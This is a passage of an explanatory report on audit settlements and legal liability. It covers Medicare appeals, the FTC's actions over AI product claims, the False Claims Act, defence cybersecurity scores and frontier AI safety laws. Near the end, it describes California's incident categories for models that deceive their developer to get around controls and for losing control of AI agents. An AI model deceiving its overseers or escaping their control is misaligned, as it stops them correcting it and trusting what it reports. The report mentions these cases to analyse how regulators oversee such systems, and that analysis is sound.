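Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, has negotiated over audit findings on a much larger scale. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the programme and hires contractors to audit hospitals' bills, using medical records that the hospitals write and keep. Some of these contractors, called the Recovery Auditors, earn a contingency fee based on the improper payments they find.

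According to Ropes & Gray's *CMS Offers Global Settlement of Inpatient Status Claims with Pending Appeals* (2014), auditors had long targeted hospital stays of two days or less. They often accepted that a patient needed the treatment but decided that the hospital should have provided it without admission, usually at a lower price. Even when the records were accurate, the criterion was a problem because two doctors could read the same file and disagree about whether admission was reasonable.

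Hospitals filed more appeals than the system could handle. On 1 July 2014, more than 800,000 Medicare appeals were awaiting a hearing before an administrative law judge, according to the American Hospital Association's *CMS updates Medicare appeals settlement numbers*. At the end of August, CMS offered to pay hospitals 68% of the disputed amount if they dropped their appeals over whether patients admitted before October 2013 should have been admitted.

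The figure was close to the rate at which judges were deciding for hospitals, according to JD Supra, which also reports the hospital association's claim that hospitals won nearly 70% of appeals. The offer therefore resembled a settlement on the hazards of litigation, but it applied an average chance of winning to every claim. A hospital with a 90% chance of recovering $10,000 and another with a 30% chance would both get $6,800.

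CMS's *Hospital Appeals Settlement for Fee-For-Service Denials Based on Patient Status Reviews* (2014) required each hospital to include all its eligible claims, so none could settle its weak claims and keep appealing its strong ones. A hospital with mostly strong claims could still reject the offer. Becker's Hospital Review's *Settlement split* reports that even claims a hospital had already lost before a judge were eligible if it was appealing to a higher level. However, CMS excluded claims it had denied because the hospital failed to submit medical records, so hospitals could not collect 68% on them.

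Delay made the offer more attractive. A hospital that expected to recover 75% of the disputed amount on appeal in three years, and discounted future money at 5% a year, would value that recovery at 0.75 ÷ 1.05³ ≈ 65% of the disputed amount today, before legal costs and any interest Medicare might owe. Taking 68% now would be the better choice.

CMS eventually paid 2,022 hospitals nearly $1.47 billion for about 346,000 claims, according to RevCycleIntelligence, or about $4,250 per claim. Deciding those claims individually would have taken years. But the settlement did not end the backlog. CMS had called the offer "one-time", yet its *Hospital Appeals Settlement* (2016) announced a similar process two years later, and in 2018 a federal court ordered the government to clear the remaining appeals by 2022.

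The settlement also made the official record less informative. Neither side admitted fault, the claims stayed marked as denied in Medicare's database, and CMS did not plan to publish the agreements. A count of denied claims would include some that hospitals had a good chance of winning and for which Medicare had paid 68%. Nobody could tell from the payment whether a particular patient should have been admitted.

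### Extrapolation in Medicare Advantage

Many Medicare members get their coverage from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. CMS pays these insurers more for members with certain illnesses, such as diabetes or heart failure. The insurers report the diagnoses, so each one is part of a payment claim. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* puts improper payments in Medicare Advantage at $23.9 billion in 2026, or 5.7% of the total. This figure includes payments with inadequate paperwork, so it is not an estimate of fraud.

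CMS checks the diagnoses through risk adjustment data validation (RADV) audits. It selects 35 to 200 members from an insurer's contract and gives the insurer five months to submit their medical records, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Doubles Down On RADV Audit Changes*. The insurer can submit at most two records for each category of diagnosis, since one valid record is enough to support the payment. If neither record is valid, CMS can reclaim the extra money.

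The biggest dispute is whether CMS can also extrapolate, which means applying the sample's error rate to members whose records nobody checked. Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* gives an example in which CMS has paid $1 billion under a contract and finds that 5% of the sampled diagnoses are unsupported. Extrapolation would give an overpayment of $50 million.

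Suppose the sample contained 200 diagnoses worth $3,000 each, and ten were unsupported. Without extrapolation, the insurer would owe only $30,000. An extrapolated total would be imprecise because the sample is small. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 200), or about 1.5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 8%, or from $20 million to $80 million. Under a method it announced in 2012, CMS would have demanded only the low end of a 99% interval, about $10 million here, resolving much of the sampling uncertainty in the insurer's favor.

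For audits of payments made for 2020, CMS chooses members from the quarter its models rank most likely to produce overpayments, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods And Instructions* (2026). Even a random sample from this group could support extrapolation only to that group, because members outside it probably have fewer unsupported diagnoses.

Insurers also object that the payment rates contain errors. CMS sets the rates using data from traditional Medicare, where some diagnoses are also unsupported. Suppose diabetes adds $1,000 to a patient's annual costs, but one in ten patients recorded as diabetic does not have it and adds nothing. The average added cost for recorded patients is $900, so CMS pays insurers $900 per diagnosis. If an audit then reclaims the money for every unsupported diagnosis, the insurer keeps $900 for each patient who does have diabetes,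 $100 less than the disease adds in costs. A "fee-for-service adjuster" would reduce the recovery to allow for this. CMS accepted the need for one in 2012 but announced in 2018 that it no longer thought one necessary.

Mintz's *The RADV Odyssey* (2025) shows how much money is at stake. For payments made in 2007, CMS audited 37 contracts without extrapolating and identified $13.7 million in overpayments. The health department's inspector general extrapolated from its own audits and alleged hundreds of millions of dollars in overpayments. In 2023 CMS adopted a rule that allowed extrapolation without the adjuster.

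In September 2025 a federal judge in Texas vacated this rule in a case brought by the insurer Humana. He ruled that the agency's reasons for dropping the adjuster were not a "logical outgrowth" of those in its 2018 proposal, according to Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS's 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits* (2025). Agencies must meet this test so that the public can comment on their actual reasoning before a rule takes effect. The government appealed, and at a hearing on 5 October 2026 the appeals court seemed hesitant to accept its argument, according to Brewer's *5th Circ. Hints CMS Medicare Advantage Rule May Violate APA* (2026).

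In November 2026, CMS proposed essentially the same provisions again, which would let it extrapolate for payments from 2018 onward without an adjuster. Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS's CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026) describes the legal challenges as ongoing and reports that CMS expected to begin issuing findings for 2018 and 2019 by the end of the year. The proposal, which is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, includes a hardship exception for insurers that cannot get records. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Seeks to "CRUSH" Fraud, Waste, and Abuse in Federal Health Programs* (2026) points out that a doctor's ordinary failure to reply would not qualify, and insurers could not appeal CMS's decision.

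An insurer negotiating now has to guess which rule will apply. In the example above, it owes $30,000 under one rule and perhaps $50 million under the other, so even a 10% chance of the second rule affects its expected payment more than all the disputed diagnoses in the sample combined. More medical records would do little to help it predict which rule will apply.

### Narrowing claims about AI products

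Two sides can settle a dispute over money by agreeing on an amount in between, but there is no midpoint when they disagree about whether a company ran a particular test. To settle a dispute about a statement, they have to change its wording or restrict future claims. Several US settlements over AI products show how regulators do this.

Workado sold software for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text, and claimed it was over 98% accurate on all types of text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the underlying model's developers had trained or fine-tuned it to classify only academic writing, while Workado's users mostly submitted marketing text. In tests, the software classified non-academic AI-written text correctly about 53% of the time, little better than a coin toss.

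The FTC's final order lets Workado claim any level of accuracy if the claim is not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for it at the time. Workado could presumably advertise a high score on academic text if it had good tests and named the type of text. The order also requires Workado to keep its evidence and report to the agency on its compliance. The new criterion is stricter than the old advertising but not very precise. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) warns that the standard for "competent and reliable" evidence about AI performance is still developing.

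Evolv sells scanners that screen people for weapons at schools and stadiums. The FTC alleged that the company claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student at a school. Officials made the system more sensitive, and its false alarm rate rose to 50%.

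Evolv had also advertised an outside report as the work of a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the FTC's allegation that Evolv helped design the report's tests and worked with its publisher to remove negative information. An auditor who relied on this report would have mistaken evidence the company had influenced for independent evidence, which is similar to the mistake in the Wirecard case.

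The settlement bans Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy, their costs and the results of any testing. Evolv can still call the scanners useful or publish a detection rate if the claim is true. It also had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. But NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* summarises a news report that schools and stadiums remained satisfied with the system. Their satisfaction does not show that the original claims were true, since a customer may never learn about a weapon the scanner missed.

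In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, meaning serious falsehoods invented by the AI. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

A rate this low is very hard to establish. To be 95% confident that it was below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. The result would also depend on what counted as severe. For five years, Pieces must either explain what any advertised measure means and how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. Pieces could still publish the same number, but customers would be better able to judge it.

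No court decided whether these companies' claims were false, so the regulators' evidence remains a set of allegations. But the settlements produced more cautious claims without years of litigation, and some require the companies to keep or publish evidence that customers previously lacked.

### Inflated claims and undecided rules

A settlement can reward an auditor for starting with an inflated demand. Suppose the auditor has a 60% chance of winning a $10 million claim and adds a $5 million claim with a 10% chance of success. If the parties settle the total at 60%, the company pays $9 million. If they value each issue separately, as the IRS manual requires, it pays $6 million plus $0.5 million, or $6.5 million. The Justice Department's tax lawyers also have a policy of conceding positions that are wrong instead of trading them for concessions.

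Medicare audits offer some evidence that auditors make inflated demands. Contractors on contingency fees had a reason to deny doubtful claims, and hospitals reportedly won nearly 70% of the appeals that judges decided. But that figure came from the hospitals' own association, and hospitals probably appealed their strongest cases, so the overall rate of wrong denials may have been much lower.

Auditees can benefit from inflated claims too. A company can advertise 98% accuracy, attract customers and narrow the claim only when a regulator objects. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that the FTC's main power to seek court orders did not allow it to make companies repay money. The agency's commissioners even disagreed about whether it could let schools cancel their contracts with Evolv. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024)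 called this a remedy that Congress had not authorised, while Ferguson thought it was at the edge of the FTC's authority but lawful.

If the only consequence of a false claim is having to stop making it, the company loses little by narrowing the claim. Breaking an FTC order can bring fines, so repeating a false claim is riskier than making it the first time. A settlement may also leave other liability in place. Medicare's agreements with hospitals, for example, did not stop investigations into fraud.

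Critics also object that settlements leave the rule undecided. The hospital settlement did not determine which patients hospitals should have admitted before October 2013. CMS covered later admissions with a new rule based mainly on whether a doctor expected the patient to stay at least two midnights. The rule gave auditors a clearer criterion, which individual settlements would not have done.

Litigation does not always settle the rule either. WilmerHale's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* (2025) describes a 15-year dispute over extrapolation, and the Texas judge decided his part of it on procedural grounds. It is probably better to settle ordinary cases and take a few to court to establish the rule. The IRS does something like this. Its *Settlements by Counsel* says that IRS lawyers generally consider a case suitable for settlement unless the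 government has almost no risk of losing or the agency has designated the case for litigation.

Publication can make it harder to hide the facts in a settlement. The FTC published the Workado claim, the test result and the proposed order, then gave the public 30 days to comment, whereas CMS did not intend to publish its agreements with hospitals. Regulators may also negotiate commitments from AI developers, as California did with OpenAI in 2025. Such an agreement could require a developer that narrows a safety claim after an audit to publish the old wording beside the new, with the date and reason for the change. Otherwise, someone reading "we tested eight of our nine new models" would not know that the company had first claimed to have tested all nine.

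## Turning a finding into liability

An audit finding can cost the audited party money without a court deciding that the party did anything wrong. A taxpayer with no receipts loses the deduction, and a hospital may have to return the payment for a bill that its files do not support. Liability for making a false claim usually carries heavier penalties, but whoever brings the case has to prove more.

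Suppose the AI company in the earlier example stands by its claim that it tested every new model before release, and the auditor finds no results for the ninth model. The claim is then unsupported, but a court would need evidence that it was false. Depending on the law, the other side might also have to prove what the company knew at the time, that the falsehood could have affected someone's decision (materiality), and that it caused a loss. The table compares three kinds of US law.

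| Law | Required state of mind | Decision to which the falsehood must be material | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, in most states | Knowledge or recklessness | That of the person deceived | Required, and the person must have relied on the statement |
| False Claims Act | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard | The government's decision to pay | Required for damages but not for penalties |
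| Ban on deceptive business practices, enforced by the FTC | None | Consumers' choices | Not required for an order to stop |

The FTC could therefore act against Workado's accuracy claim without proving that anyone at the company had lied.

### Honest error, recklessness and knowledge

Suppose the ninth model's test finished three weeks after the release, so the company's claim was false. The manager who signed the claim may have made an honest error, such as misreading 4 March as 3 April in a log. She was negligent if a careful manager would have noticed the mistake, but neither fraud nor the False Claims Act normally covers negligence. She was reckless if a colleague had warned her that the test was probably late and she signed without checking. She was deliberately ignorant if she told her staff not to send her the dates because she suspected a problem. She had actual knowledge if she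 had read the late result.

These categories are harder to apply to a whole company. An engineer may know that the test was late but not know about the claim, while the person who writes the claim knows nothing about the test. In a 2010 case against the defence contractor SAIC, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government could not prove knowledge under the False Claims Act by combining facts that different employees innocently held. Requiring a named official to sign each claim after making reasonable inquiries would make this defence harder to use.

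### The False Claims Act

Congress passed the Act in 1863 because it feared that suppliers were defrauding the Union Army, according to the Department of Justice's *The False Claims Act* (2011). The Act applies to payment claims, but a false compliance claim can make a payment claim false too. A contractor that lies about its safety checks to get an invoice paid may be liable even if it delivered everything on the invoice.

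Under the text published by GovInfo, a violator owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty of $5,000 to $10,000, adjusted for inflation. By 2025 the adjusted penalty was $14,308 to $28,619 for each false claim. If a contractor sent 20 false invoices and the government paid $200,000 more than the work was worth, the contractor would owe $600,000 in damages and at least $286,160 in penalties. A court can reduce the damages to double the loss if the contractor reports the violation within 30 days of learning about it, before knowing of any investigation, and cooperates fully.

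The government has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, so poor records hurt it more here than in a tax dispute.

The Act excludes tax claims. It also would not cover a safety claim that an AI developer made only to the public, but it could cover the same claim if the developer repeated it to win a government contract. Frontier AI laws have their own penalties.

### Whistleblower suits

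A private person can sue under the Act on the government's behalf (a qui tam suit). The whistleblower files the complaint in secret, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. The whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds if it does, and can otherwise continue alone for 25% to 30%, as National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025) explains.

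These rewards can help with the completeness problem, because an employee may know about a test that nobody ran or a report that someone deleted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam*, a whistleblower cannot collect by copying an earlier suit, and generally cannot collect by relying on information that is already public. Employers can also face liability for retaliating against a whistleblower.

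Several defendants argue that the arrangement is unconstitutional. In 2019 a family doctor, Clarissa Zafirov, sued her employer and several Medicare Advantage insurers, alleging that they had exaggerated patients' illnesses to get higher payments. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed the case, ruling that whistleblowers who bring such suits wield enough government power to be federal officers, and that Zafirov had not been properly appointed as one.

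The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states, reversed this ruling on 1 September 2026. It held that a whistleblower is not an officer, because she does not occupy a "continuing position" established by law (National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo*). The court sent two other objections back to the Florida judge: that the suits give executive power to private people, and that they interfere with the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out. The defendants had until 30 November to petition the US Supreme Court, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

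The Supreme Court takes a case if four justices vote to hear it. Seyfarth counts at least three who have shown interest in the question, including Clarence Thomas, who wrote in a 2023 dissent that these suits inhabit "something of a constitutional twilight zone". Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* describes two other appeals in which defendants have preserved similar arguments. If the Court ended whistleblower suits, the Justice Department could still enforce the Act, but employees would have much less reason to bring it evidence.

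### Implied claims and materiality

Many false claims don't mention the rule the claimant broke. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether such a claim can violate the Act.

Yarushka Rivera, a teenager, received treatment at a mental health clinic in Massachusetts. She had a bad reaction to a drug that a staff member prescribed, and later died of a seizure. Her parents discovered that most of the people who treated her lacked the required licences or supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, using codes for particular kinds of therapy and identification numbers for particular kinds of professional. The clinic did not state in any of the bills that its staff had licences.

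The Court ruled that the bills could still be false. Anyone reading that a certain type of professional had provided counselling would probably assume that the clinic met the basic licensing rules. A claimant can therefore be liable if it makes specific statements about what it provided and leaves out a violation that makes them misleading. The Court did not decide whether every request for payment implies that the claimant has followed the relevant rules.

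The violation also has to be material, a standard the Court called demanding. Labeling a rule a condition of payment in the contract is not enough to make every violation of it material. Otherwise, the government could require health contractors to use American-made staplers and sue any that used foreign ones. Courts should consider whether the violation was minor and how the government usually responds to such violations. If it regularly refuses to pay when it learns of them, that is evidence that the violation is material. Paying a claim in full despite actually knowing about the violation is strong evidence that it is not.

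Under this test, a government takes a risk when it relies on a rule it hasn't enforced. Suppose an agency's contract with an AI developer requires safety tests before every model update, and officials have approved ten invoices knowing that some tests were late. The developer could argue that the next late test was not material either. The agency would have a stronger case if it had withheld payment or objected in writing the first time a test was late.

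### Ambiguous rules after SuperValu

The US Supreme Court considered state of mind in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023). Public insurers often capped what they paid for a drug at the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. Whistleblowers alleged that two chains, SuperValu and Safeway, charged many customers a discounted price but reported their higher list prices to the insurers. A pharmacy that listed a drug at $40 but sold it to most cash customers for $10 could argue that "usual and customary" meant the list price.

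A lower court ruled for the chains. It held that they could not have acted knowingly if their conduct fitted a reasonable reading of the phrase and no authoritative guidance had warned them against it, even if they did not believe that reading at the time. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach and ruled that whether a defendant acted knowingly depends on what it actually knew and believed. The Court compared the phrase to a road sign telling drivers to go at a reasonable speed. The sign is vague, but a driver knows what it means if a police officer has just told them that anything over 50 is unreasonable.

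A company can no longer escape liability just because its lawyers later find a reading that would make its claim true. Suppose the AI company's framework requires tests before "deployment", and it gave the ninth model to 200 customers before testing it. It might argue that this was a trial rather than a deployment. That defence would be hard to believe if a manager had written "this is obviously a deployment" in an email at the time.

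Ambiguity still protects companies. The court may decide that a trial was not a deployment, and that the claim was therefore true. Or it may decide that the trial was a deployment but that the staff honestly believed otherwise, so they did not knowingly make a false claim. To prove that they knew, the government has to find evidence of what they believed, most of which will be in the company's own messages. A framework that defined "deployment" as access by any customer would remove both arguments.

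Proving that a company knowingly submitted false claims may gain the government little without proof that it lost money. SuperValu went to trial after the Supreme Court's decision. In 2025 a jury found that the company had knowingly submitted false claims, but that the whistleblowers had not proved the government lost money as a result.

### "We believe we comply"

A statement of belief is harder to challenge than a statement of fact. "We tested all nine models" is false if the company tested only eight, but "We believe we comply with our safety framework" can be honest even if the company does not comply.

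The US Supreme Court considered this kind of wording in *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case about a pharmacy company that had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But a statement of opinion can be untrue if the speaker doesn't hold the belief or if the sentence contains a false fact, as in "we believe we comply because we tested all nine models" when some were not tested. An opinion can also mislead by leaving out facts about its basis. Investors would expect a company that says it believes its conduct is legal to have looked into the question seriously, so the statement could mislead them if the company had never consulted a lawyer or knew that the government disagreed.

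An investor who sues on that last ground has to identify the missing facts, which is difficult without access to the company's files. An auditor can avoid the problem by asking the company to state what it did and when, and to leave its beliefs out of the claim.

Professional judgment raises a similar difficulty under the False Claims Act. In *AseraCare* (2019), the Eleventh Circuit ruled that a reasonable disagreement between doctors about whether a patient was terminally ill did not make a hospice's bill false. Some other appeals courts take a broader view of falsity. If an auditor merely disagrees with an AI company's assessment that a risk was "acceptable", the finding may be useful but a weak basis for liability.

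### Defence contractors' cybersecurity scores

US defence contractors have made compliance claims about their own computer security for years. Their contracts require them to protect sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings, under a federal standard called NIST SP 800-171, which contains 110 requirements. Since late 2020, many contractors have had to assess themselves against the standard and send the Defense Department their score.

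A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on the requirement's importance. If it fails eight five-point requirements, six three-point ones and ten one-point ones, its score is 110 − 40 − 18 − 10 = 42. The lowest possible score is −203. A contractor cannot calculate a valid score without a system security plan, which describes its computer systems and how it protects them.

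The department could read the scores but had checked few of the systems they described. In 2019, before scoring began, its inspector general found that contractors did not consistently use the required protections. Much of the later evidence came from employees.

Two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team sued the university, and the Justice Department joined the case in 2024. The department alleged that Georgia Tech had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist, and that a laboratory doing defence research had lacked required antivirus software. Georgia Tech settled for $875,000 in September 2025 without admitting liability. MORSE, an aerospace engineering firm, had reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant told the firm that its real score was −142, but MORSE did not correct the reported score until June 2023, three months after receiving a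 subpoena. According to SecurityWeek, the firm agreed to pay $4.6 million after a whistleblower accused it of inflating its score and of other failures.

Other settlements concerned missing protections rather than a false score. Alston & Bird reports that Raytheon and two related companies paid $8.4 million in May 2025 over 29 contracts and subcontracts. The government alleged that Raytheon had used an internal system for this work without the required security plan and controls. A former director of engineering brought the case and received about $1.5 million. LOGZONE, a logistics firm, paid $507,144 in June 2026 over two Navy contracts. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor, Signals Increased FCA Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the agency that oversees defence contracts helped with the investigation. Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity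 as a False Claims Act* describes a settlement that Honeywell Aerospace reached three months later.

Illumina's case extended the same theory to a product. Hogan Lovells' *Recent developments in FCA cybersecurity enforcement for government contractors* reports that the company paid $9.8 million in July 2025 over allegations that it sold the government gene-sequencing machines with vulnerable software and had no adequate way to find and fix the flaws. The government alleged that Illumina had falsely claimed to follow cybersecurity standards, and argued that this made its claims for payment false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine.

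Courts have tested few of these theories. The Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* (2026) states that the LOGZONE claims are only allegations. The government could have serious trouble proving materiality at trial, because the scoring method has no universal pass mark and officials kept paying contractors while knowing that many had gaps. The rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne argued that officials had known about its shortcomings and given it contracts anyway. A judge sent the issue to trial in 2022, and the company settled for $9 million soon after the trial began.

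The loss would also be difficult to calculate. If a contractor delivers working radar parts but keeps the drawings on an insecure server, nobody can easily say how much less the parts are worth.

### Third-party certification

The Defense Department's remedy for unreliable self-assessment was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). For many contracts involving sensitive information, an accredited private firm would assess the contractor, which would choose and pay it. A senior official at the contractor would also have to affirm every year that the company still complied. The department published the main rule in October 2024 and planned to introduce the requirements in four phases:

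- From 10 November 2025, contractors would assess themselves as a condition of new contracts.
- From 10 November 2026, many would need a certificate from an outside assessor.
- From 10 November 2027, those with the most sensitive work would need an assessment by the government.
- From 10 November 2028, the requirements would apply to all relevant contracts.

The second phase never began, because the department suspended it on 13 July 2026 and ordered a 60-day review. Self-assessments remained compulsory. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) reports that the department would rely on them and on selected government-led assessments in the meantime. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that on 3 September the department told its contracting officers to remove third-party assessments from contracts.

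The main reason was cost. The department cited estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needed an outside assessor and $388,600 for one that could assess itself. If the two groups are comparable, a small business would still pay about two-thirds of the cost without the outside assessor. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also argued that compliance "doesn't equal security" and shows only a contractor's position at one point in time.

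Neither complaint shows that contractors' own scores are reliable, though both are reasonable criticisms of the programme. The outside assessors had problems too. The department's inspector general recommended a quality check to confirm that each assessor had met all 12 requirements before being authorised (Mondaq's *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks*). The Cyber AB, which authorises the assessors and has an obvious interest in the outcome, wants to keep private certification and reduce its unnecessary costs.

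The department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The suspension was still in force on 18 November, when small contractors testified in Congress. The head of a five-person company said it had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that witnesses also blamed unclear labelling of sensitive information, which leads companies to protect far more than they need to. As in the dispute over short hospital stays, clearer criteria might reduce the cost of checking.

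For now, the government depends heavily on whistleblowers and the threat of liability to keep the scores honest.

### Audit reports as evidence

The largest of these settlements shows how an assessment can become evidence against the company that commissioned it. In November 2026, ILC Dover, an aerospace manufacturer, and its affiliate ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million over payment claims from January 2018 to October 2024. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that consultants had told the companies in November 2018 and September 2024 that their systems lacked dozens of required controls. The government calculated that the scores would have been −59 and 21 if the companies had kept the security plans required for scoring. The companies did not admit liability, and their former director of cybersecurity will receive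 $2.35 million.

The first report, in November 2018, made it much harder for the companies to claim from then on that they did not know. A lawyer can use a report to prove that a company was warned, even if some of the report's details are wrong. To prove the violation itself, the lawyer may need the underlying records or the auditor's testimony. US civil courts generally admit factual findings from official government investigations unless there is reason to distrust them, but opponents are more likely to object to a private auditor's report as hearsay.

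A favourable report can help the defence show that the company honestly believed its claim, but only if the company gave the auditor the relevant facts. A report based mainly on management's assertions, like PwC's on Facebook, would be weaker support. An unfavourable report can also help the defence if the auditor sent it to the government and officials kept paying in full, because the company can then cite *Escobar* to argue that the violation was not material. An agency that receives a critical audit report should therefore decide promptly whether to withhold payment, demand a correction or record why it is continuing to pay.

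### Does liability make companies write less down?

Some evidence suggests that lawsuits change behaviour. The economist Jetson Leder-Luis studied successful whistleblower cases about Medicare billing and estimated that $1.9 billion in settlements prevented about $18.9 billion in spending. He could use Medicare's payment data to track billing after a case. But for most claims about conduct, a fall in reported violations could mean either better conduct or worse records.

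Google responded in the opposite way. In 2008, when it faced antitrust scrutiny, it told employees to be careful what they wrote and stopped saving internal chats by default. A federal judge who ruled against Google in an antitrust case in 2024 criticised how far it had gone to avoid creating a paper trail, although he did not penalise it for this. Google's policy shows that a large technology company can do much of its business without keeping its conversations, though not how common the practice is.

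Some contractors might conclude from the ILC case that they should not hire a consultant, or that they should hire one through a lawyer and claim privilege over the report. The False Claims Act limits the first strategy by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. But a company that has never looked for a problem may be merely negligent, and it is hard to prove that it avoided looking on purpose.

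Governments can reward companies that look for violations and report what they find. Aero Turbine, a defence contractor, and its private equity owner received credit for disclosing cybersecurity violations and settled for $1.75 million (Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims with PE Firm and Government Contractors*). The US Environmental Protection Agency has long reduced penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. But the economists Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that most disclosures under that policy concerned fairly minor matters, such as reporting and record-keeping. Companies may have found few serious violations or chosen not to report the ones they found.

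Requiring companies to create specific records, such as dated test results, deals with the problem more directly, because a missing record is then a violation whatever the company knew. The government's allegations against ILC included the missing security plans themselves, so having written nothing down was no defence. Engineers at an AI company might still avoid discussing a test result candidly in writing, which would leave an auditor with the score but little evidence of how managers interpreted it.

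## Legal powers to check frontier AI developers, and their first uses

Several governments now require frontier developers to publish safety claims and to keep or submit some of the records behind them. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar ones. The EU's AI Act gives officials the strongest powers to demand evidence. Regulators have used these laws only a few times. The most serious case so far, California's lawsuit against OpenAI, relies instead on much older rules about deceptive business practices and public nuisance.

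### What each law requires

The template for the American laws is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new model summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

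A developer writes its own framework, but breaking it is now illegal. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the state can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement or fails to comply with its framework. A developer can change its framework, even to drop an inconvenient commitment, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

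Before passing the bill, legislators reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted false statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. In the earlier example, the AI company whose manager misread a date might escape a penalty for its false claim. It could still face one for testing the ninth model too late, because the exemption doesn't cover breaches of the framework.

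They also made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause harm. Under the final law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer that repeatedly lost control of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) might have little to report if nobody was hurt.

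New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 have much of the same structure. The table compares them with SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The penalties listed are maximums.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must state | How they manage catastrophic risks, and what they found for each new model | Much the same, plus registration details | Much the same, plus registration details | How they built and tested the model and, for the riskiest models, how they assess and reduce risks |
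| Who can demand records | Attorney general, through general investigative powers | Attorney general, through general investigative powers | Attorney general, who also receives the full audit report, as does the state's emergency agency | European Commission, which can also demand access to the model |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself |
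| Penalty for a false statement | $1 million per violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations | Attorney general enforces the law | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Penalty for withholding | $1 million for failing to send a required document | Same as for a false statement, if the law requires the document | Attorney general enforces the law | Same as for a false statement |
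| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025, Commission's powers from 2 August 2026 |

California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. In all three states, the developer first decides whether an event meets the definition, so an official who receives no report cannot tell whether nothing happened or the developer decided that an event didn't qualify.

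### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first US state to require frontier developers to have their compliance audited. Law firms' summaries disagree on some of the law's dates. Cooley, a US firm that advises technology companies, says the law takes effect and the audits begin on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date gets 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

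The auditor must judge whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, assess its internal controls, and identify any material departures from the requirements. Since the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, this should bring claims such as "we tested every new model before release" into the audit. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

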